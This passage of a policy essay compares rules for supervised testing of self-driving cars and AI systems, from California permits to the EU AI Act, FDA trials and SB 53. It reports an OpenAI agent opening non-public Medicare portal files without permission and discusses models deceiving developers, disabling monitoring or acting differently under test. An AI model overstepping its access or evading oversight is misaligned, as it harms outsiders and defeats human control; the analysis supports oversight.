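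### Tesla in California

Tesla is a harder case. Its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software is still a Level 2 system, and the driver is responsible for the car at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Tesla also runs a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with human drivers who use this software. California treats the service like a limousine company, according to *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) from Teslarati, a site for Tesla enthusiasts.

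Tesla holds California's permit for supervised testing, but it recorded no autonomous test miles there in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026). It had documented only 562 miles since 2016. Armenio notes in *Tesla Cybercab faces a setback* that staying at Level 2 spares Tesla many of the reports that companies such as Waymo and Zoox must file.

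Tesla fairly clearly wants its cars to drive themselves. It told investors that customers' cars may be able to drive unsupervised within its robotaxi zones from the second quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). It already carries passengers without a supervisor in Texas and Florida. The DMV could therefore argue that Tesla designed the Bay Area cars "with the goal" of driving themselves.

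Tesla could reply that a level describes a feature, not the company's ambitions. The regulation also refers to features that meet the definition "when engaged", and Tesla tells its customers that the software is not fully autonomous. If hoping to reach Level 4 later were enough to require a permit, a carmaker could need one for ordinary lane-keeping.

The DMV may also be cautious about classifying Full Self-Driving as an automated driving system because of the practical consequences. California bans driving in autonomous mode on public roads except under its testing and deployment rules. Tesla's Bay Area drivers would have to qualify as test drivers, and Tesla could not charge passengers under a testing permit. Private owners could not count as testers, because the regulation limits testing to a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees. Read strictly, the rules would bar owners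 from using the software until Tesla obtained a deployment permit.

Under the present rules, a company that has an employee supervise unfinished software needs a permit, a training programme and a check of the employee's driving record. If it sells the software to a customer as Level 2, the customer needs only an ordinary licence, although she has the same job of noticing when the car goes wrong.

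Because Tesla stays at Level 2, its Bay Area trips do not count towards the 50,000 supervised miles that California requires before driverless testing of most cars. Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, according to Newsmax. The mileage rule gives developers a reason to classify their tests honestly, but only if they want to go driverless in California.

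### Moving the supervisor out of the driver's seat

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with human monitors in the front passenger seat. Other companies support their cars from an office. California distinguishes a remote driver, who can steer and brake in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal but does not drive it.

| Position | What the person can see | What the person can do | What slows the response |
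|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | The road, directly and in the mirrors | Steer, brake and accelerate | Her own reaction time |
| Passenger seat | Nearly the same view | Warn, grab the wheel, or press a stop button if the car has one | Reaction time, an awkward reach, and the time the car takes to obey |
| Remote driver's desk | What the cameras and other sensors send | Steer, brake and accelerate while the connection works | Reaction time and the delay in both directions |
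| Remote assistant's desk | Usually the same kind of pictures | Advise the car, change its goal or order a stop | All of the above, and often a wait for the car to ask |

In the imaginary test drive at the beginning of this account, a monitor in the passenger seat could have seen the man at the kerb and pressed a stop button. She would have had more trouble with the bus, because stopping would have left the car in its path and she would have needed to steer. A remote assistant might have learned of neither problem, since the car did not detect its mistake and would not have requested help.

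California requires a supervised test car to have a test driver in the driver's seat, which it defines as a position from which a person can perform the driving task. A car with only a passenger-seat monitor or a remote supervisor therefore needs a driverless testing permit, and its developer must first complete the supervised miles. Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying the public in Dallas in November 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). It has no driver's seat under California's definition, so it would need the same permit, and Tesla would have to log the supervised miles in another model. A rule that requires only an operator "in the vehicle" would be much easier to satisfy.

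### How much does a delay matter?

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and her commands take time to reach the car. Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, and a person on board would brake at 7 metres per second squared and stop just short of a pedestrian. If a remote driver reacts equally fast but the connection adds a delay, the car reaches the pedestrian while still moving:

**impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × initial speed × delay)**

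| Total delay | Extra distance before braking | Speed at the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 12 mph |
| 0.25 s | 5 m | 19 mph |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 27 mph |
| 1 s | 20 m | 38 mph |

A quarter of a second matters even though it is much shorter than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the pooled experiments. A braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres, so without those metres it hits the pedestrian at a considerable speed. These figures also assume that the connection holds. If it fails, the remote driver can do nothing, and the car has to stop safely by itself.

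For driverless tests, the California DMV requires a developer's safety case to state the average and maximum delay between the car and the remote assistant, and to describe how the developer tested that its operations can handle that delay. The regulation sets no limit on the delay. It also does not expressly require the developer to report the delay to a remote driver, who needs a fast connection more than an assistant does.

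### What California asks of remote staff

| Subject | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Needs an individual permit | Needs none |
| Licence and record | Licence held for three years, with the same record checks as a supervisor in the car | Valid driving licence |
| Training | Training and assessment for each type of task | Training and assessment for each type of request |
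| Staffing | Developer describes how it assigns people | Developer also describes how it decides how many people must be available |
| Fatigue | Developer describes its risk assessments and how it will reduce fatigue and resulting errors | No equivalent duty |
| Stopping the car | Must be able to bring it to a controlled stop and keep it there | Same |

The duty to stop matters after a crash like Cruise's, in which the car moved off with a pedestrian underneath. A remote worker could have kept the car still only if she had seen the pedestrian on camera and the car had waited for her to respond.

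Requiring a fatigue assessment only for remote drivers is hard to justify. Drivers need to react faster than assistants, but an exhausted assistant can still cause a crash by telling a stationary car that the way is clear.

A bill before Congress would be stricter about remote work on trucks and buses. Any time spent monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time under the federal limits on working hours (Mondaq, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). Remote staff who drive would also have to be qualified as commercial drivers and work in the United States.

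### How many cars can one person look after?

A person who has to catch failures without being prompted can barely supervise more than one car. If she divides her attention equally between two, each goes unwatched half the time, and if a failure leaves her three seconds to react, they may run out before she looks back.

An assistant can serve more cars because she waits for them to call. Suppose each car independently needs help for a fraction *p* of the time and one assistant serves *N* cars. When a car calls, the chance that at least one of the others already needs her is roughly:

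**1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)**

If each car needs help 2% of the time, this chance is about 17% with 10 cars, 32% with 20, and 55% with 40. Companies can shorten the wait by pooling their assistants, so that a call goes to whoever is free. Pooling works less well when many cars need help for the same reason. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's self-driving cars have come under scrutiny over traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage. If an outage turns off the traffic lights across a district, staffing based on average demand may be far too low.

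California requires developers to explain how they choose their staffing level but does not cap the number of cars per person. Under the federal truck bill, a committee would recommend how many vehicles one person "may be responsible for without reducing the level of public safety", as Mondaq quotes it. Any such limit should depend on the person's job, because a number of vehicles that suits an assistant would be dangerously high for a supervisor.

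### Testing in another state

Texas and Arizona mainly regulate vehicles without a human driver. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, a company needs authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before carrying passengers or freight commercially with no human driver. In 2018, Arizona asked for little more than written statements. It put a similar approach into statute in 2021, and also requires a plan for how driverless cars will deal with the police. Neither state requires a California-style permit for tests with a driver at the wheel, so neither checks in advance how the developer trains or monitors that driver.

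Other places limit the number of cars or forbid driverless ones. Washington, D.C., allows tests only with an operator in the vehicle, according to Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026). In August 2026, Nevada allowed Tesla 10 robotaxis in Las Vegas, limited to 45 mph, after the company had asked for up to 5,000, as Popa reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (2026).

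Tesla's progress in Austin shows how quickly a company can stop using supervisors under lighter rules. It removed them from some cars in January 2026, seven months after the service opened, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. The change was gradual. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) described the fleet as apparently fully autonomous only in August. Across all its cities, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and a million by early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

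Tesla also reported no "notable incidents" up to July. Even if that means no injuries, a clean record over 380,000 miles is compatible with a rate of one injury per 127,000 miles, about ten times RAND's figure for human drivers. In October NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, and it put the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The petition does not prove that the cars speed, but a developer would ideally find that sort of fault while somebody could still press the brake.

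### Would federal law displace state permits?

Congress can override state rules, which lawyers call preemption. Two bills introduced in 2026 would do so to different extents.

The SELF DRIVE Act covers cars as well as trucks. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) quotes a Sidley Austin lawyer who said the draft would cut the "patchwork" of state testing and permit rules "to tatters". The bill would replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a national database, and states could no longer demand crash reports that the database already covered. Companies would report their mileage quarterly, but only for commercial trips that earn revenue. The federal data would therefore omit the mileage of supervised tests without paying customers, so it could not be used to calculate their failure rates.

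The BUILD America 250 Act would cover trucks and buses that operate between states. Mondaq reports only that a House committee approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2, in May 2026. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a safety standard, and manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that their vehicles were at least as safe as human-driven ones. The bill would apply existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws to automated trucks, which could override requirements such as California's 500,000 supervised miles. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* points out that the bill would not by itself permit any new driving.

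The committee responsible for cars had not agreed on the SELF DRIVE Act then. In July the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme "with preemptive authority", according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). If joining such a programme exempted a company from state permits, it could choose between California's conditions and the federal ones, and would presumably choose the easier set.

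### The arguments for one rule and for many

The developer of a truck driving from Texas to California may have to satisfy different rules in each state along the way. The chief executive of Kodiak, a truck developer, welcomed the BUILD America bill because it would replace these rules with a single standard, according to FreightWaves. Developers also object to particular requirements. Tesla told the California DMV that it questioned the need for minimum mileages and for testing on the state's own roads, and called the reporting duties "overly burdensome", Newsmax reports.

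Some old rules impede automation for little benefit. Federal law requires warning devices to be placed on the road around a stopped truck, which in effect requires a person on board. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) says that Aurora and Waymo submitted studies in which drivers reacted similarly to cab-mounted beacons and to warning devices on the road. The companies had an interest in that result, but their proposal would also spare human drivers a dangerous walk along the road. Aurora eventually got a waiver, which it has to renew every three months.

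Tesla's complaint about mileage is partly right, since 50,000 miles without a crash proves very little. It is a less convincing explanation for why Tesla has no driverless service in California. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the California DMV, told reporters that "regulators are ready, and they are not". As of February 2026, Tesla had not applied for any permit beyond its first.

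States that want to keep control can cite California. In November 2026, its DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after several cars drove into active construction zones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide and said it had filed two recalls. Waymo's cars had no supervisors, but a state could use the same power against a supervised fleet. Without state permits, the public would have depended on NHTSA or Waymo itself to stop those trips.

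State officials also answer to the people who share the roads with the cars. Adam Holmes, the sponsor of an Ohio bill, wants statewide rules so that the state keeps "positive control" as fleets expand from small areas, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*. He is also using the developers' argument against a patchwork of rules, because his bill would stop Ohio's cities from writing their own.

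Congress could make the rules more uniform without making them lighter by requiring every state to check supervisors' training and attention, while letting states add conditions for local roads. A company in Uber's position in 2016 would then have less to gain by moving to Arizona. Developers would not get the full uniformity they want, because some differences between states would remain. Removing state permits before a federal standard exists would be worse for supervised testing, because NHTSA has already declined to make developers submit even a safety self-assessment.

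## Which rules already bind AI systems tested under human oversight?

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act is the nearest equivalent to a testing permit for AI systems in general. It lets a developer test a "high-risk" system on real people if a regulator approves the plan and qualified people oversee the test. Like California's regulation, it requires a supervisor but does not require anyone to measure how well the supervisor performs. It has little practical force yet because the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules in July 2026.

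The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, migration control and biometric identification. Annex I lists laws on products, such as lifts and medical devices, in which AI may serve as a safety component. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the July changes in the text of the Act.

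### Approval for a test on real people

The AI Act exempts most research and testing that takes place before a product goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Suppose a company has built software that ranks job applicants, and wants to try it on 2,000 real applications to a supermarket chain. Article 60 sets these conditions:

| Subject | What the company must do |
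|---|---|
| Plan | Describe the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and send this to the national market surveillance authority |
| Approval | Wait for approval, though 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law rules that out |
| Registration | Register the test under a single EU-wide number |
| Time limit | Finish within six months, or within a year if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs longer |
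| Consent | Get informed consent from the applicants, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason |
| Oversight | Have suitably qualified people, with the necessary capacity, training and authority, oversee the test effectively |
| Reversal | Make sure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the software's outputs |
| Serious incidents | Report them, and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test |

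The 30-day rule protects developers from the open-ended reviews that California allows. But an understaffed authority may approve a test without anyone reading the plan. This could easily happen, since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the July changes, acknowledges that member states have been late to set up their governance arrangements.

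These rules require consent from the people involved in a test, a protection that pedestrians don't have when a prototype is tested on the road. The police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test does not harm the people involved and their data is deleted afterwards.

The duty to make outputs reversible has no real counterpart in road testing either. A failure that a car's supervisor misses may hurt somebody within three seconds, whereas a recruiter who misses a bad ranking can still correct it the following week. Reversibility makes a high miss rate less dangerous, but only if somebody eventually finds the mistake. If the recruiter reads only the 50 highest-ranked applications, she will never see a good candidate ranked 1,400th.

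The Act does not specify how many hours of training the people overseeing a test need, how many decisions one person can check, or what share of errors they may miss. A company could formally comply by assigning a qualified recruiter who approves every ranking in two seconds. The market surveillance authority could find this out, because it can inspect a test without warning and demand information such as how often the recruiter overruled the software and how long she spent on each case. The European Commission must also specify what a testing plan has to contain, and could require such figures from everyone who runs a test.

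If a serious incident occurs or the company breaks the conditions, the authority can suspend the test, end it or order changes. The company remains liable for any damage.

### Cars under the AI Act

Cars, trains and aircraft fall under separate EU product laws, so Article 60 does not cover them. The July amendments added Article 60a, which lets each member state create its own framework for testing AI in these products. A framework must include a testing plan agreed with the authority. It also carries over most of Article 60's conditions, including effective oversight by qualified people.

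It does not carry over the duty to make outputs reversible. This is realistic, since nobody can reverse a collision, but it makes the test depend more on the supervisor catching failures in time. The condition on consent does carry over. The Act defines a test's "subjects" as the people who participate in it, so the condition probably covers passengers but not passers-by, whose consent seems impossible to get on a public road.

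### Regulatory sandboxes

A developer can also test inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which it agrees a plan with the authority and works under the authority's guidance for a limited time. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The July amendments moved the deadline for doing so from August 2026 to August 2027.

A sandbox can include real-world tests only if the authority and the developer agree on suitable safeguards. The authority can suspend a test if no measure effectively reduces a significant risk. It can also waive Article 60's six-month limit and its duty to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A closely supervised test seems unlikely to need the second waiver.

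A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act if something goes wrong, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. This reduces the temptation to hide failures. The authority also works with the developer throughout, so it is more likely to notice if a supervisor merely approves whatever the system produces, although Article 57 does not require it to check for this.

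### Over-reliance and competent overseers

Once a high-risk system is in ordinary use, Articles 14 and 26 govern human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it safely.

The provider must also enable these people "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output. But a warning about over-reliance does not prevent it, as the crashes on the Volvo test track showed. A provider could probably satisfy this part of Article 14 with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual, without testing whether either helps people catch more errors.

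The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each checker independently missed 10% of false matches, both would miss 1%. In practice, the same resemblance may mislead both checkers, which would reduce the benefit. National or EU lawmakers can also drop the requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match in these fields could lead to an arrest.

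Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

"Authority" and "support" are useful additions to the usual list because a junior recruiter may see that a ranking is wrong but not dare to overrule software that her manager paid for. The logs are also useful because an auditor could sample old decisions and find the errors that overseers let through. The Act requires the deployer to keep the logs but does not require anyone to analyse them this way.

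### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and Article 60 extends the duty to real-world tests. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
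- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act also sets deadlines of two days for disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other incidents, counted from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

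The list includes harms that a crash-reporting rule would not, such as illegal discrimination by recruitment software. But like the federal rules for vehicle crashes, it leaves out near misses. If an overseer stops a system a moment before it does serious damage, the provider does not have to report it under Article 73.

### What applies now

The July amendments left these provisions with very different starting dates:

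| Provision | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Staff knowledge of AI | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Article 55 | The most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Articles 60 and 73 | Real-world tests and incident reports | August 2026, at least formally |
| Article 57 | Sandboxes | At least one for each member state by August 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, August 2028 for regulated products |

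*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same dates for high-risk systems and calls the change a significant postponement. The EU says it postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance harder than expected.

Articles 60 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk has been postponed. The company testing its recruitment software could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so it does not need approval. An authority could reply that Article 60 refers directly to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. The company probably has the better argument if it faces a fine, since penalties need a clear legal basis. A cautious developer might still apply for approval.

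Even after these dates, many existing systems will be exempt. A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start to apply will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Only one duty already in force concerned overseers' knowledge, and it has become weaker. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that staff who operate AI systems had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". It now requires them to take measures to support its development. The European Union says that strict obligations did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. This is fair for a shop using a chatbot, but the weaker duty also applies to a company whose staff supervise an experimental system.

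### How medical device trials do it

The United States has regulated tests of unfinished medical devices for decades. Before a company can test on patients a device that poses a significant risk, it has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The study can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. An institutional review board, an ethics committee, must also approve the study. A software developer testing a high-risk diagnostic tool would follow the same process as an implant maker.

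The company, called the sponsor, must choose investigators, usually doctors, who are qualified by training and experience. It must also appoint a monitor to oversee the study's progress. If the sponsor finds that an investigator is not following the agreed plan, it must promptly either get her to comply or stop supplying her with the device and end her participation.

In clinical trials regulated by the FDA, a monitor from outside the treatment room checks the investigator's work, and the FDA can inspect the records of both. The AI Act and California's vehicle rules have no equivalent to the monitor. One weakness of this arrangement is that the sponsor chooses and pays the monitor. Another is that monitors mainly check whether investigators obtain consent, follow the plan and record data accurately, not necessarily whether a doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis from the software.

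Trials can also reveal such mistakes through patient follow-up. If the software overlooks a tumour and the doctor agrees with it, a scan six months later may show the tumour they both missed. By contrast, nobody follows up with a pedestrian after a test car narrowly misses him.

The rules also set deadlines for responding to unexpected harm. An investigator must report a serious effect that the study plan did not anticipate to the sponsor and the review board within ten working days of learning of it. The sponsor must investigate and report to the FDA, the other investigators and every review board involved within ten working days of first receiving notice. The FDA may therefore learn of the effect up to 20 working days after the investigator does. If the sponsor concludes that the effect presents an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the study within five working days of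 reaching that conclusion, and no later than 15 working days after first receiving notice.

Four weeks is slow compared with the five days for a serious vehicle crash. But a trial usually has a limited number of patients, whom doctors know and can contact, while the defective software in one test car may also be running in a hundred others.

This system would be hard to copy for AI products that change every few weeks. A trial tests a fairly stable device on a defined group of patients for a stated purpose. An AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks on a computer with little step-by-step instruction, may do thousands of different things on websites whose owners don't know about the test.

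### General-purpose models

The models behind such agents are general-purpose, so they do not fit easily into a law organised around particular uses. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the most capable of them, classed as models with "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", though the article does not set a number of days.

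A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains the obligations in Article 55 of the EU AI Act in more detail, and following it is one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow the Californian law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

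| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
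| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same kind of incident as in California | 72 hours |

California's term covers four kinds of event:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
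- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic" risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The first three kinds of event all require actual harm. The fourth does not, which makes it the closest thing in these laws to a duty to report near misses. For example, it would cover a model that disabled its own monitoring during an office task, if the episode showed that catastrophic risk had increased. The developer would have to make that judgement about its own product.

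None of these three rules requires a developer to get permission before a test. Under the EU code, a developer sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks when it releases the model, but does not wait for approval. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. These summaries give the state some information about tests that the public never sees, but the state has no power to refuse the tests.

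The rules do not require any check on the people who supervise the models either. A company could comply with SB 53 without training the employees who watch its agents, limiting how many agents each employee watches or measuring how many failures the employees miss. If it promised such measures in its framework, it would have to keep the promise, which gives it a reason to promise little.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires companies to be audited. An audit examines what a company already does and doesn't grant permission to test. It could reveal bad supervision if the auditor reads the logs and compares the failures in them with those that employees caught. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own published framework will learn nothing about supervisors if the framework doesn't mention them.

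The Medicare case shows how much these gaps matter in practice.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. The portal holds aggregated statistics, and officials believe the agent did not see anyone's personal medical information. OpenAI said its models took actions it did not intend.

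The Australian government says that OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not notify it until 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more exact chronology, based on documents tabled in parliament:

- **19 June:** the agent accesses the files.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI has documented the access internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails the Australian agency that runs the portal.
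- **11 September:** the agency sees the email.

The company therefore took up to 54 days to document what its agent had done, and at least 29 more to tell the people whose files it had opened. The table shows whether each rule would have covered the event, and when a report would have been due if the deadline had started on 12 August.

| Rule | Report due | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 15 August | No, because it was not yet in force |
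| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful, because the breach may not count as serious and took place outside the EU |
| US medical device trials | 26 August | No, included only for comparison |
| California's SB 53 | 27 August | Apparently not, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 27 August | No, because this was not a high-risk system on the EU market |

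OpenAI missed even the longest of these deadlines by two weeks, but it probably did not break any of the rules. It also did not need permission for the training run. Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, and the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Training an agent on live websites does not fit that definition well, even though the websites are real.

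The event showed that the agent would open files it had no permission to open, and that OpenAI could take weeks to find out. As with the test car that failed to slow for the man at the kerb, nobody was hurt, but the next portal might hold patients' records. A defender of the present thresholds could still say that they worked as intended, because the agent only read some statistics, and a regulator that received a report each time this happened might overlook something worse.

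Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a developer to notify the owner of a system its agent has entered, although the owner is best placed to close the gap and check what else happened. Under SB 53, a report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and under the EU code, to the AI Office in Brussels. OpenAI did tell the owner, but BOL News reports that it wrote to a general inbox. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person.

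### When does a developer "know"?

All these deadlines start when somebody knows something, but they differ in what that person must know:

| Rule | What starts the clock |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident |
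| US medical device trials | The sponsor first receives notice of the effect |

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When the governor announced the agreed law that December, she described the deadline as 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident occurred. That wording could allow much later reports. Suspicious log entries may support a reasonable belief as soon as an engineer finds them, but if the company's lawyers take three weeks to determine that the entries amount to an incident, the 72 hours would start only after that determination.

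In the Medicare case, OpenAI's systems could have recorded the agent's activity on 19 June, the day it happened. If a machine's record counted as knowledge, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 July. That would be harsh, because a company can store millions of records that nobody has read. If only an employee's recognition of the problem counts, the 15 days began no later than 12 August. They might have begun earlier, because the company had documented the access by then, and somebody must have noticed it before that. If the company had to finish its investigation before it "knew", the notice on 10 September might have been on time.

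The middle reading is the most natural one for a word like "discover", but it gives companies that supervise their agents badly more time to report incidents, because they discover them later. Suppose one developer reviews its agents' logs every day and another reviews them every 90 days. With a 15-day deadline, the first would have to report an incident within about 16 days of its happening, while the second could take up to 105 days, and both would comply with the law.

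## What would sound conditions for supervised AI tests look like?

Current rules for AI systems leave it almost entirely to developers to find out how well their human supervisors perform. Stricter conditions could be modeled on those for road testing because, like a test vehicle, an AI agent that acts through software tools such as an email account or a payment system can affect strangers while a person supervises it. The conditions would need some changes, since approving payments is a different job from watching a road.

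### From roads to software tools

| Road test | Test of an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Authorised scope: the purposes, tools, accounts, data, spending limits and hours that the permit covers |
| Takeover | Halting the agent or refusing one of its actions |
| Crash | An unauthorised effect on an outsider, such as a deleted file or a mistaken payment |
| Near miss | An out-of-scope action that somebody stops in time |
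| Miles driven | Actions taken, or hours of running |

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes borrowing the idea of an operational design domain for AI in general, and observes that most algorithm audits examine a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea to banking and insurance and lists 52 possible uses. An agent that receives a request outside its assessed domain should halt, refuse or pass the request to a person.

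An agent's scope is harder to define than a car's. A car can detect rain or the edge of its map. An agent with access to a mailbox can email anybody in the address book, although its user may have wanted it only to reply to one customer. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what its user intended. A permit should likewise list the agent's purposes as well as its tools.

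An "outsider" here is anyone who has not agreed to take part in the test. By this definition, it was the equivalent of a crash when the OpenAI agent opened files on Australia's Medicare portal, even though nobody was hurt.

Actions are a less uniform measure than miles. Reading a delivery date and paying an invoice each count as one action, so a developer could halve its failure rate by having the agent read twice as many delivery dates. Developers should therefore report each type of action separately.

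### How the supervisor's job differs

A developer can make a software agent hold each action until a person approves it, whereas the supervisor of a car can't pause it in front of a pedestrian to think. The agent's supervisor then needs good judgement more than quick reactions. But waiting for approval removes much of the benefit of using an agent. An agent that takes 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day takes one every 2.9 seconds, about as long as the average takeover took in the driving experiments.

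One person may also supervise several agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. When the work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing it step by step. There is no settled limit on how many agents one person can watch.

Many actions are hard to judge on sight. A pedestrian is easy to recognise, but a command to delete files may look much like a command to tidy them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a supervisor who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command.

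Some harm takes time to appear. If an agent copies a password into a public document, a thief may not use the password for weeks. A week without complaints is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a week without crashes, and the developer has to retain its logs and keep looking for harm after the test ends.

AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a staged trial could underestimate the failure rate in live work. A regulator should treat the trial's rate as provisional, start the live test with few actions and low spending limits, and recalculate the risk from the live logs.

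### How well do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

The largest direct test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which used to ask for permission before most actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an artificial coding environment. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

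Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was making the automated check the default in place of manual approval. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. Still, the miss rate was 86% for commands that Anthropic chose because they were obviously dangerous.

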